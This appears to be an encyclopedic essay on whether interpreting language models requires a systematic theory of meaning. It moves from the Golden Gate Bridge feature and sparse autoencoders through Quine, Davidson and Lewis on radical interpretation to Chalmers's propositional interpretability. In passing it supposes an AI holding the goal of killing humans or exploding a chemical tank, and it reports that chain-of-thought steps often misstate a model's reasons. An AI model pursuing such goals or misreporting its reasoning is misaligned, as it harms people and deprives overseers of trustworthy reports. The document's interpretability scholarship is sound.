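# Whether Interpreting AI Systems Requires a Systematic Theory of Their Meaning

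## What it means to interpret a language model

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand. Much of its recent work concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of its results are statements about meaning, for example that part of a network represents a city, a grammatical category, or a square on a game board. Philosophers have long argued over what makes statements like these true of people and their words. Some think that explaining what a speaker means requires a systematic theory of the speaker's whole language and mind. There is now disagreement about whether interpreting a language model requires such a theory too.

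The most familiar example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported breaking down the model's internal activity into as many as 34 million components, called features. The feature with this label, number 31164353, was most active on passages that mention the bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find it. When they raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" (recounted in Beckmann and Queloz, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the example before adopting a "behaviorist framework" for what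 features mean, and it puts the word "meaning" in quotation marks.

Suppose a researcher says that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. What would make that true? Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature that responds to the bridge might represent bridges in general, or famous landmarks. So Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the bridge was reliably present when the feature was active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, use a rubric to grade how well about a thousand instances fit the label. Those with strong activity all fit well, but the weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader's notes on the paper, objects to the label on the ground that most of the time that the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

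More measurement could settle that objection, or at least lead to a better label, but a deeper objection would remain. Any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that rise and fall with what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz imagine a sceptic who says that a quantity that tracks the bridge need not be *about* the bridge in the way a person's thought of it is. They reply that the feature must do more than track the bridge. It must also play a causal role in what the model goes on to write, and there must be a difference between applying it correctly and applying it incorrectly. The experiment of turning the feature up supports the claim that it plays a causal role. Whether these are the right requirements depends on what representation is, and experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet cannot settle that by themselves.

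### The text, the internal states and the system

Claude's sentence "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" raises three separate questions. What do the words mean? Does the feature that caused them represent the bridge? Did Claude believe it was a bridge when it wrote them?

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the arguments about each, which have little in common. Several philosophers hold that the words in a model's text refer to things in the world because the training data links them, through a long chain of human usage, to whatever people first used them to name. On that view, the output can be about the bridge even if nothing inside the model counts as a belief. On internal states, Millière and Buckner cite Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who find good evidence that models have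 internal representations but think it debatable whether these amount to full beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the system as a whole. People say, and mean literally, that a chatbot answered their question. Since answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, Cappelen and Dever think that whatever justifies saying the chatbot answered also justifies saying it has beliefs and intentions, without looking inside the network.

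### How a model turns text into numbers and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. The word "it" starts with the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, weighted by how relevant they are. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". After the last layer, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

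A language model's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values it computes in turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every token. From here on, "feature" means a direction or unit in the activations to which researchers give a label. A direction is a fixed way of combining the numbers in a vector, and researchers can measure how much of that combination any activation contains. Templeton and colleagues found their features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of active components. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still debate how well the technique works.

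Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge itself. Philosophers distinguish the two as *vehicle* and *content*. The direction in Claude's activations is the vehicle, and the bridge is the content if the label is right. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are useful for, similarly distinguishes a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that an input may or may not have.

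A researcher can describe a language model's computation completely without mentioning bridges or assuming that the tokens mean anything. Saying that a direction represents the bridge adds a claim about meaning to that description, and the debate is over what justifies that claim.

### Content, representation and propositional attitudes

The *content* of a word, sentence or internal state is what it means or is about, and anything with content can be correct or incorrect. A *representation* is an internal state that has content, so it can misrepresent what it stands for. Engineers often use "representation" for any pattern of activation, and in that sense the claim about the bridge would be trivially true.

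Millière and Buckner find that philosophical theories of the stricter notion have converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information in what it does next. Neither condition guarantees that the state can be wrong. If flies usually set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do, then on a theory based only on causes the state's content is "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Its response to a bee counts as a mistake only if something else makes detecting flies the state's function.

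Grammar provides an example of what error in a language model might look like. Suppose a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the model's activations, shows that the relevant internal state was set to "plural". Researchers then change only that state to "singular", and the model produces the right verb. Millière and Buckner count this as evidence that the state misrepresented the subject, but only for someone who already has a theory that the state was supposed to track grammatical number.

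A *proposition* is what a whole sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "The Golden Gate Bridge is large" expresses a proposition, but "the Golden Gate Bridge" alone does not. A *propositional attitude* is a state, such as belief, desire or intention, that takes a proposition as its object. One can believe that the bridge is large, hope that it is, or suppose it for the sake of argument. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives an example of why both notions matter for AI. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which one, we would still want to know whether the system has it as a goal or as a belief about what somebody else intends.

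Chalmers divides interpretability into *behavioural*, which studies only a system's inputs and outputs, and *mechanistic*, which studies what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability can be *algorithmic*, studying the procedures a network carries out, such as a circuit of several chained attention operations, or *representational*, studying what its internal states stand for. Representational interpretability can in turn be *conceptual*, identifying concepts such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge", or *propositional*, identifying propositional attitudes. Chalmers thinks that propositional interpretability matters most for safety and that the field has made the least progress on it. His long-term aim is a running log of a system's attitudes.

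On this scheme, the bridge feature belongs to conceptual interpretability, but other features may not represent concepts as clearly. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. As Chalmers remarks, a person can be a sycophant without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may mark a trait of the system and have no content at all.

### Three things "a systematic theory of meaning" can be

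People who say that interpretation needs a systematic theory of meaning may be asking for any of three things.

One is a *compositional* theory, which derives the meaning of every sentence in a language from a limited stock of words and rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) traces the usual argument that such theories exist to the logician Gottlob Frege. People understand sentences they have never met before, and the natural explanation is that they know the words and how their meanings combine. If the words in a model's English output mean what they mean when people use them, much of the theory for that output might already be available. No comparable theory is available for activations. Someone would have to discover how an internal state for *Australia* and one for *hot* combine into a state with the content that Australia is hot, and Chalmers thinks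 there is a long way to go.

Another is a *holistic assignment*, which requires an interpreter to work out a system's meanings, beliefs and desires together, because evidence about any one of them depends on assumptions about the others. If someone points at the Golden Gate Bridge and says "that's the Brooklyn Bridge", they may have a false belief about the bridge or use the name in an unusual way, and an interpreter can't tell which from the utterance alone. Donald Davidson and David Lewis proposed in the 1970s that interpreting a person from scratch must be done this way. Davidson also wanted a compositional theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his interpreter constructs a theory that is "supposed to systematically entail the meaning of the speaker's sentences."

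The remaining candidate is a general *metasemantics*, an account of what gives something the content it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the study of table manners. An anthropologist can record which acts a community counts as rude, which is like semantics, the assignment of meanings to expressions. She can also ask what it is about any community that puts one set of manners in force there rather than another, which is like metasemantics. In an example from Chalmers that is closer to neural networks, the claim that a certain neuron represents edges is semantics, while the claim that it does so because of its causal connections with edges is metasemantics.

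Philosophers who accept one of these demands may reject another. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore insist on compositionality and use it to argue against holism. They argue that if the meaning of a phrase consisted in the inferences people draw from it, as many holists think, it would not follow from the meanings of the phrase's parts. People infer from "it is a pet fish" that it weighs less than three ounces, but they don't infer this from "it is a pet" or from "it is a fish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) contrasts them with Robert Brandom, who keeps holism and gives up strict compositionality. He claims that the meanings of all the expressions at one level of complexity still fix the meanings at the next level up, and that this is enough to explain how anyone learns a language.

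A metasemantics need not involve either of the other two. The causal account of the edge-detecting neuron assigns content to something that is not part of a language and has no desires, and it can be applied to one neuron at a time. Conversely, a linguist can write a compositional semantics for English without having a view on why English words mean what they do.

Even "holism" covers several views. Holists agree that the content of a sentence or attitude depends on its place among many others, but they can differ over which others. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes a picture of meaning that language models seem to embody, on which a word's meaning depends on how near it is to other words in the model's vector space. This is a holism about words that doesn't involve beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes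 to Meaning Holism* describe a "merely metasemantic" holism, on which all of a person's beliefs help to fix what her words mean, but many different sets of beliefs would fix the same meanings, so she can change her mind about elephants without changing what she means by "elephant".

### Four positions and two disputed points

There are broadly four views about what is needed to support a claim like the one about the bridge. The first, which follows Davidson and Lewis, is that such claims depend in the end on a theory that assigns meanings, beliefs and goals to the system as a whole. The second is that a general theory of content is enough, since it can explain what makes a given state represent the bridge without requiring us to interpret the rest of the network.

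A third answer comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and philosophers who follow him. They think it is a mistake to demand a theory beneath the use of words, and would replace it with a surveyable overview, which arranges uses so that their connections are plain. The fourth answer, which is closest to how interpretability researchers usually work, is that local descriptions of one feature or mechanism at a time are enough, as long as they survive testing. Williams and colleagues give this some philosophical support, although they also think researchers should study theories of content. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and would judge each proposed decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

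These positions disagree in part about whether the evidence determines a single interpretation. The bridge feature might stand for the bridge or for talk of the bridge, and it is not obvious that any pattern of activations and outputs would favour one reading over the other. If none would, there may be no fact about which label is correct.

Researchers also may not be able to identify beliefs and goals one at a time. Chalmers gives a common rule of thumb that a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. By this rule, a researcher who reports that a model has a certain goal has already assumed something, and perhaps a good deal, about what the model believes.

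## Radical interpretation and the systematic theory of meaning

Davidson and Lewis asked what an interpreter could work out about a person without taking any beliefs, goals or meanings for granted. Their problem developed from a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as her first guess at a translation.

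She can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who volunteers a remark says only one of them, so she can't learn from listening that he would have agreed to "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". She has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether he agrees, disagrees or does neither. To do that, she first has to find his words for "yes" and "no". If she has narrowed them down to "Evet" and "Yok" but doesn't know which is which, she can repeat his own remarks back to him. The word he usually answers with is probably "yes".

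The linguist is investigating what Quine calls the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, which is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, together with the set that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye, or its equivalent for another sense. Quine speaks of stimulations rather than objects because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. He allowed the linguist no evidence beyond behaviour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that the only physical facts relevant to translation were facts about what speakers are disposed to say. If two translations both fit those facts, there would be no further facts for either to get right.

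Stimulus meaning has two shortcomings. First, it mixes what a sentence means with what the speaker knows. Quine imagines a local fly that stays near rabbits. A speaker who knows about the fly might assent to "Gavagai?" after a poor glimpse of an animal and a good look at the fly, while the linguist, with the same view, would not say "Rabbit". Second, matching whole sentences does not match the words in them. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing won't separate these, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but only if she had already translated "the same".

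Quine was more optimistic about some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence the speaker would assent to produces one he would dissent from, and vice versa. An expression that joins sentences means "and" if he would assent to the compound exactly when he would assent to both parts.

### Why Davidson wanted a theory of the whole language

A translation manual only pairs sentences. As Piers Rawling points out, someone could know that a French sentence translates a German one without understanding either. Davidson, who was Quine's student, wanted a theory that would let anyone who knew it understand the speaker.

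Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, connects understanding new sentences with learning a language, since a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules must be enough for endlessly many sentences. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, quotes the underlying argument from a 1965 essay, which says that each new word or rule takes some time to learn and that nobody suddenly acquires an ability to grasp the meanings of sentences "on no rule at all". A learnable language must therefore have a finite number of basic expressions, and a theory of the language must show how the meaning of everything else depends on them. Ludwig concludes that a piecemeal account, which ignores the full range of sentences in which an expression occurs, is inadequate. This requirement applies to theories of languages and doesn't settle whether anyone has to interpret the states inside a speaker's head together.

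A systematic theory of meaning needs rules for combining words, and assigning each word an object as its meaning doesn't provide them. Davidson's example is "Theaetetus flies". If the name stands for the man and the verb for the property of flying, the result is a list of two things, and a list isn't true or false. Adding a relation that ties the man to the property only makes the list longer. An example of a combining rule is that "the father of", followed by a name, refers to the father of whoever the name refers to. This rule also covers "the father of the father of Annette" and every longer phrase of the kind, without assigning an object to "the father of" itself.

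For whole sentences, the obvious aim is a theory that entails a statement of the form "s means that p" for each sentence s. Davidson thought that the logic of "means that" would be at least as hard to explain as the language itself. He replaced it with a form that the logician Alfred Tarski had used to define truth for formal languages:

s is true if and only if p.

A good theory for German would imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call such consequences T-sentences. Tarski required that the sentence after "if and only if" translate the quoted one. Davidson couldn't assume translation, since he was trying to clarify meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, in 1973 he weakened the requirement so that T-sentences only have to be true.

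### A truth theory for a very small language

Suppose that a speaker lives with a dog and a cat and talks about nothing else. Her language has two names, "Bilo" and "Tamu", two predicates, "sork" and "vesh", and the words "ne" and "ka". A name followed by a predicate is a sentence. Putting "ne" in front of a sentence makes another sentence. So does joining two sentences with "ka" and putting brackets around the result (in speech, the brackets are pauses). An interpreter has run Quine's tests and thinks that "ne" means "not" and "ka" means "and". She proposes theory A, which follows the pattern of one that Ludwig gives for a fragment of French:

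1. "Bilo" refers to the dog.
2. "Tamu" refers to the cat.
3. A name followed by "sork" is true if and only if what the name refers to is asleep.
4. A name followed by "vesh" is true if and only if what the name refers to is outdoors.
5. "ne" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
6. Two sentences joined by "ka" are true if and only if both of them are true.

There are endlessly many sentences, because "ne" and "ka" can apply to sentences that already contain them, but these six axioms cover them all. Here is how the interpreter derives the truth condition of "ne (Bilo sork ka Tamu vesh)":

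1. By axiom 5, it is true if and only if "(Bilo sork ka Tamu vesh)" is not true.
2. By axiom 6, "(Bilo sork ka Tamu vesh)" is true if and only if "Bilo sork" is true and "Tamu vesh" is true.
3. By axioms 3 and 1, "Bilo sork" is true if and only if the dog is asleep.
4. By axioms 4 and 2, "Tamu vesh" is true if and only if the cat is outdoors.
5. So the whole sentence is true if and only if it is not the case that the dog is asleep and the cat is outdoors.

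Whether the dog is asleep varies from hour to hour. Davidson deals with this by treating truth as a relation between a sentence, a person and a time. For example, "I am tired" is true when spoken by a person at a given time if and only if that person is tired at that time. In the small language, "asleep" means asleep at the time the speaker holds the sentence true.

The interpreter's evidence is the table's ten invented observations, each with a sentence that the speaker held true at the time. Theory B is theory A with the names swapped, so "Bilo" refers to the cat and "Tamu" to the dog.

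| | What is happening | Sentence held true | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog asleep indoors, cat awake outdoors | Bilo sork | true | false |
| 2 | Dog asleep indoors, cat awake outdoors | Tamu vesh | true | false |
| 3 | Dog awake outdoors, cat asleep indoors | Tamu sork | true | false |
| 4 | Dog awake outdoors, cat asleep indoors | ne Bilo sork | true | false |
| 5 | Both awake outdoors | (Bilo vesh ka Tamu vesh) | true | true |
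| 6 | Both asleep indoors | (Bilo sork ka Tamu sork) | true | true |
| 7 | Dog asleep outdoors, cat awake indoors | (Bilo sork ka Bilo vesh) | true | false |
| 8 | Dog awake indoors, cat awake outdoors | ne Bilo vesh | true | false |
| 9 | Dog asleep indoors, cat awake indoors | ne (Bilo sork ka Tamu vesh) | true | true |
| 10 | Dog awake indoors but lying still with its eyes shut, cat awake outdoors | Bilo sork | false | false |

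On theory A nine of the ten sentences are true, and on theory B only three are. The principle of charity therefore favours theory A. Davidson thinks that charity of this kind is unavoidable. An interpreter who accepted theory B would have to suppose that the speaker is wrong seven times out of ten about two animals in plain view. She would then have little reason to think that the speaker was talking about those animals at all. (Charity does not exclude every rival, since someone who swapped the names and altered the predicates to compensate would get the same verdicts as theory A.)

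Counting true sentences isn't always enough to choose between theories. Suppose the interpreter changes theory A so that "sork" means "is indoors". Nine of the ten sentences still come out true, as they did under the original theory. The original fails only in row 10, where the speaker takes a motionless dog to be asleep, as anyone might. The changed theory fails only in row 7, but there it has her believing that the dog is indoors and outdoors at once. Davidson tells interpreters to maximise a speaker's consistency as well as her agreement with them, which favours the original theory. He also says that no single principle determines how best to apply charity, so there is no formula for trading consistency against agreement.

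A well-known objection to using truth conditions in this way is that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, simply because both sentences are true, yet nobody would learn what "Snow is white" means from that. In 1967 Davidson answered that this odd result would be acceptable if it came from a theory that gave correct results for every sentence on the basis of its structure, though he found it hard to see how it could. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further replies from 1975. The first is that an axiom connecting "Schnee" with grass will give the wrong truth conditions for other sentences, including "Das ist Schnee!", which German speakers say while pointing at snow. The second is that T-sentences are supposed to be laws, which would still hold if snow were some other colour.

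In the small language, the speaker's changing verdicts rule out many wrong theories. A theory on which "Bilo sork" is true if and only if grass is green would fail as soon as the dog woke up. The objection has more force for sentences whose truth never changes, because the interpreter has to rely on how the speaker uses the same words in other sentences.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

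Row 10 shows why the interpreter can't determine meanings first and beliefs afterwards. On theory A, the speaker has a false belief about the dog. But suppose "sork" means "is lying still with its eyes shut". If the animals in the other rows have their eyes shut only when they are asleep, all ten sentences are true and the speaker has made no mistake. The interpreter can't tell from the table which reading is right, which is the same problem as with the rabbit and the fly. As Davidson writes, "We do not know what someone means unless we know what he believes", and the converse is also true.

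Davidson breaks into the circle of belief and meaning by starting with an attitude that an interpreter can recognise before she understands the language. She can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. The next step, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is to hold one factor steady. The interpreter uses the principle of charity to hold belief steady, provisionally assuming that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings. She assigns meanings on that assumption, then goes back and ascribes false beliefs where that makes better sense of the speaker. More evidence can help with row 10. If the dog growls without moving or opening its eyes, and the speaker at once stops holding "Bilo sork" true, "asleep" is the better reading.

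In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that the evidence for an interpretation can't include detailed information about what speakers believe and intend. A theory of interpretation must therefore interpret their utterances and specify some of their beliefs at the same time. He compares this with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Someone who turns down a bet on a horse may think it will lose, or may not care much about the prize. We can't separate how likely she thinks an outcome is from how much she wants it by looking at a single choice, but we can with a large enough pattern of choices.

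Davidson also draws the stronger conclusion that nobody can have just one belief. To believe that the dog is asleep, a speaker must have many other beliefs, such as that dogs are animals, that sleeping animals wake up, and that they don't usually answer when called. She could lack one or two of these and just have odd ideas about dogs, but if she lacked nearly all of them, nothing would make her belief a belief about a dog, or about sleep. Logic also connects beliefs, since someone who believes that the dog is asleep and the cat is outdoors ought to believe that the cat is outdoors. If a speaker regularly accepted the whole sentence but rejected one of its parts, an interpreter should suspect a mistake in translating "and". The argument doesn't specify which other beliefs a particular belief requires, or how many are enough.

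*Truth and Meaning* has a similar argument about words. The meaning of a sentence depends on its structure, and we understand each item in the structure only by abstracting from all the sentences in which it occurs. So, Davidson concludes, we can give the meaning of any sentence only by giving the meaning of every sentence in the language. The theory has to cover every sentence, but an interpreter can build it without observing them all. She does need more than one sentence to interpret "sork". In row 1 the dog is both asleep and indoors, so that row can't show which of the two "sork" means. Row 7 can, with help from the meanings of "vesh" and "ka".

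### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Lewis's account sets a larger problem. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, says the account began as a response to Davidson. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks us to imagine that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and nothing about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in him is doing, his whole physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts we have to work out what Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean.

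The solution has three parts: a list of Karl's beliefs and desires as we would put them in our language, the same list as he could put it in his, and an assignment of truth conditions to his sentences. Until we know what his words mean, the two lists are separate pieces of information. For example, we might know that he could use "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express one of his beliefs without knowing whether he believes that snow is white.

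What makes one solution better than another is a set of principles that Lewis takes from the common-sense theory of persons. He thinks these principles implicitly define belief, desire and meaning, so that a system of states counts as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to them. For this reason he excludes scientific discoveries that go beyond common sense, which he thinks would change the subject. He proposes six principles:

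- **Charity:** Karl should come out believing and desiring what he ought to, allowing for mistakes we would have made ourselves with his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, ideally so that no other available behaviour would have served his desires better by the lights of his beliefs.
- **Truthfulness:** His attitudes should fit a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, he should want not to say it otherwise, and expect the same of others.
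- **Generativity:** A finite set of rules, and preferably a simple and uniform one, should assign truth conditions to his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** What he believes, as expressed in his own language, should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson starts from evidence that a speaker holds certain sentences true, which is already an attitude, while Lewis starts from evidence that includes no attitudes. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as part of his own, the part in which we know how a speaker would express his beliefs in his own language and have to work out how to express them in ours and what his sentences mean. Lewis doubts that this part has a determinate answer on its own. He thinks Davidson's method relies too much on speech and too little on other behaviour,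 and neglects language as a social practice.

Lewis prefers to begin with attitudes, using Karl's behaviour and history, with Rationalization and Charity, to work out what Karl believes and wants. At that stage, speech is just more behaviour to explain. Lewis then uses Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what Karl's words mean. In the dog example, this approach makes new evidence available. If the speaker tiptoes past the dog in row 10, and other behaviour shows that she likes to let it rest, she probably believes that it is asleep. That supports reading "Bilo sork" as an ordinary sentence that she mistakenly holds true.

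Lewis's account doesn't depend on solving the problem in a particular order. If no part could be solved separately without losing determinacy, one would have to solve all the parts together and look for the best overall fit. He says that this "would be no great defeat", because he isn't offering a procedure that anyone could follow. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask how physical facts determine mental and semantic ones.

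Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". He had asked about Karl alone, but the answer may also depend on others of Karl's kind. An interpreter who knew every physical fact about one individual might therefore still lack evidence she needed.

### Williams's recent defence

The programme still has defenders, including the philosopher J. R. G. Williams (not the Williams who wrote with Oldenburg on mechanistic interpretability), who develops a version in his 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*. *Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) defends the book's central claim that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which she responds best to reasons. This resembles Lewis's combination of Charity and Rationalization, but Williams judges interpretations by a single test, how well the agent responds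 to reasons.

The test is partly meant to exclude "twisted" interpretations, which assign bizarre meanings to all of a person's concepts but leave the truth conditions of the person's thoughts unchanged, because the oddities cancel out. Williams argues that such an interpretation makes the person a worse reasoner. When people form a general belief to explain what they see, a good explanation uses properties that can explain things, like being red. A gerrymandered substitute for redness can't explain what they see, even if it preserves the truth conditions.

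Williams's critic Dickie objects with an example in which Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do so. A demon with a tennis racquet is actually hitting the balls wherever it likes, and their colour makes no difference. Since redness explains nothing in that world, Dickie argues, Sally is no more reasonable if her concept picks out redness than if it picks out the twisted substitute. Williams replies that her conclusion, though false, is still a good explanation of her evidence. He admits that this depends on what makes a property fit to explain things. His reply fails if a property must explain something in Sally's own world, so he denies that it must. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the correct interpretation depend on a disputed question about what justifies a belief.

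Another critic, Pautz, objects to the role the theory gives a person's inner workings. Pautz thinks the correct interpretation should depend only on facts that are not hidden, including conscious experiences, actions and the sentences someone accepts. Williams disagrees. He imagines a creature that has all of Sally's conscious experiences and does everything she does, but whose inner workings are a huge lookup table from inputs to outputs. He thinks this creature would be "as dumb as a toaster" and would not share Sally's beliefs. But he concedes that his book asked for too much when it required a separate inner state for each belief, since someone with a connectionist network inside, or with no physical mechanism at all, could plausibly have beliefs without meeting that condition.

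Williams explains some content through rational interpretation, but he explains the content of experience through function. On his view, an experience represents something red and round when its function is to be produced by red, round things. If a perfect copy of Sally formed by chance in a lifeless world, its states would have no functions, so its experiences would have no content and would give it no reason to believe anything. He admits that it takes some effort to resist the opposite verdict.

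Williams's version also covers creatures without a public language. One of his examples is a creature that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If it does this because it wants exactly eleven sheep in the pen, and if the desire changes as the flock changes, Williams is willing to say it has beliefs about the number eleven. Davidson's evidence of sentences held true would not be available for such a creature.

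### What the theory is meant to explain

None of this requires speakers to derive T-sentences in their heads. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes Davidson as asking what knowledge *would* enable someone to understand another person, and what evidence could support it. Someone who knew a suitable truth theory would have most of what she needed. As Ludwig reconstructs the account, she would also have to know what the axioms state, that they use words that translate the speaker's, and how to derive the right T-sentences from them. She could then move from "'Bilo sork' is true if and only if the dog is asleep" to "'Bilo sork' means that the dog is asleep", a step the truth theory alone doesn't permit.

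Whether people have this knowledge and use it is a separate question. Davidson says that we can recognise whether a theory's consequences agree with our understanding of particular sentences while having only a "feeble insight" into the machinery behind our linguistic abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger claim that a speaker knows the theory's consequences and that this knowledge underlies her competence. The argument from learnability doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a finite being's ability must have some finite basis, and that basis could be organised quite differently from the theory's axioms. The argument also doesn't show that speakers must share a fixed set of rules, and Davidson later denied that there is any such thing as a language in the sense many philosophers had assumed.

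Some of Davidson's remarks sound like psychology. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* quotes his remark that "All understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation." Davidson explains in the next sentence that thinking about unfamiliar languages helps us notice our assumptions. Among speakers of the same language, we easily forget that we are assuming others use words as we do. On this reading, his point is about what would justify an interpretation, even when the hearer understands effortlessly.

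*Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* also quotes Davidson's more ambitious claim that an interpreter with all the relevant information could find out everything a speaker means and believes. Someone could accept that a truth theory would be enough for understanding and still reject this claim. She might think, for example, that what a state represents depends on a causal connection that holds whether or not it helps anyone make sense of the person as a whole.

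## The case for interpreting AI systems as wholes

In his 2025 paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers applies the project of Davidson and Lewis to AI. He argues that to understand what an AI system does, researchers need to know its beliefs and goals, and that a list of the concepts active inside it won't tell them this. Interpretationists go further. They think that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them, so on their view whether a model believes anything depends on its behaviour as a whole.

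### What a list of active concepts leaves out

As the example of "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" showed, the concepts active in a system don't determine what it is representing. Identifying more of the active concepts might not help. If *kill*, *humans*, *dogs* and *not* are all active, the content might be "kill humans, not dogs" or "kill dogs, not humans", so a researcher needs to know how the concepts combine.

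She also needs to know the system's attitude to the result. Suppose the system controls a chemical plant and represents a tank exploding. The same concepts could be active whether it believes that the tank has exploded or has the goal of making it explode. In the first case someone should call the fire brigade, and in the second someone should disconnect the system.

A single attitude, even correctly identified, doesn't predict much by itself. A system that wants the tank to explode will close a valve if it believes that this raises the pressure, and open it if it believes the reverse. A system that wants to keep the tank safe will do the opposite in each case. These predictions rely on what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle, which says that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. He thinks this principle is plausibly part of what believing and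 desiring are, so an interpreter who assigns either one has to consider the other.

Existing methods recover some of what is missing. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on a model that reads about a small invented world. One probe finds the names in the model's activations, another finds the countries, and a third finds which name the model has bound to which country. Together they show, for example, that the model represents a character named Greg as living in Italy. But the researchers had to choose the form of the proposition in advance, and the method isn't designed to find goals.

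In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, which gives researchers whole sentences that need no decoding. But these steps are often inaccurate about the reasons for the model's answers, and Chalmers expects them to leave out important attitudes as well.

### Attitudes without minds

Many people would object that AI systems have no minds, and therefore no beliefs or goals. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are.

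Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining *generalized propositional attitudes*, which don't require consciousness, understanding or free will. In this sense even a thermostat has a goal. In a later work, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly describes the systems people chat with as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing that thing. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is the interpretationist definition of belief, except that Chalmers offers it as the meaning of a new term and not as a theory of what belief is.

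The new term may be all a researcher needs to predict what a model will do, but it helps less with moral questions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that on one important view of harm, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Someone who holds that view will want to know whether quasi-desires count. Chalmers leaves such questions to a separate project, *mentalistic interpretability*, the study of whether AI systems have genuine mental states. He suspects that some of the disagreement will be verbal, because "belief" has several meanings.

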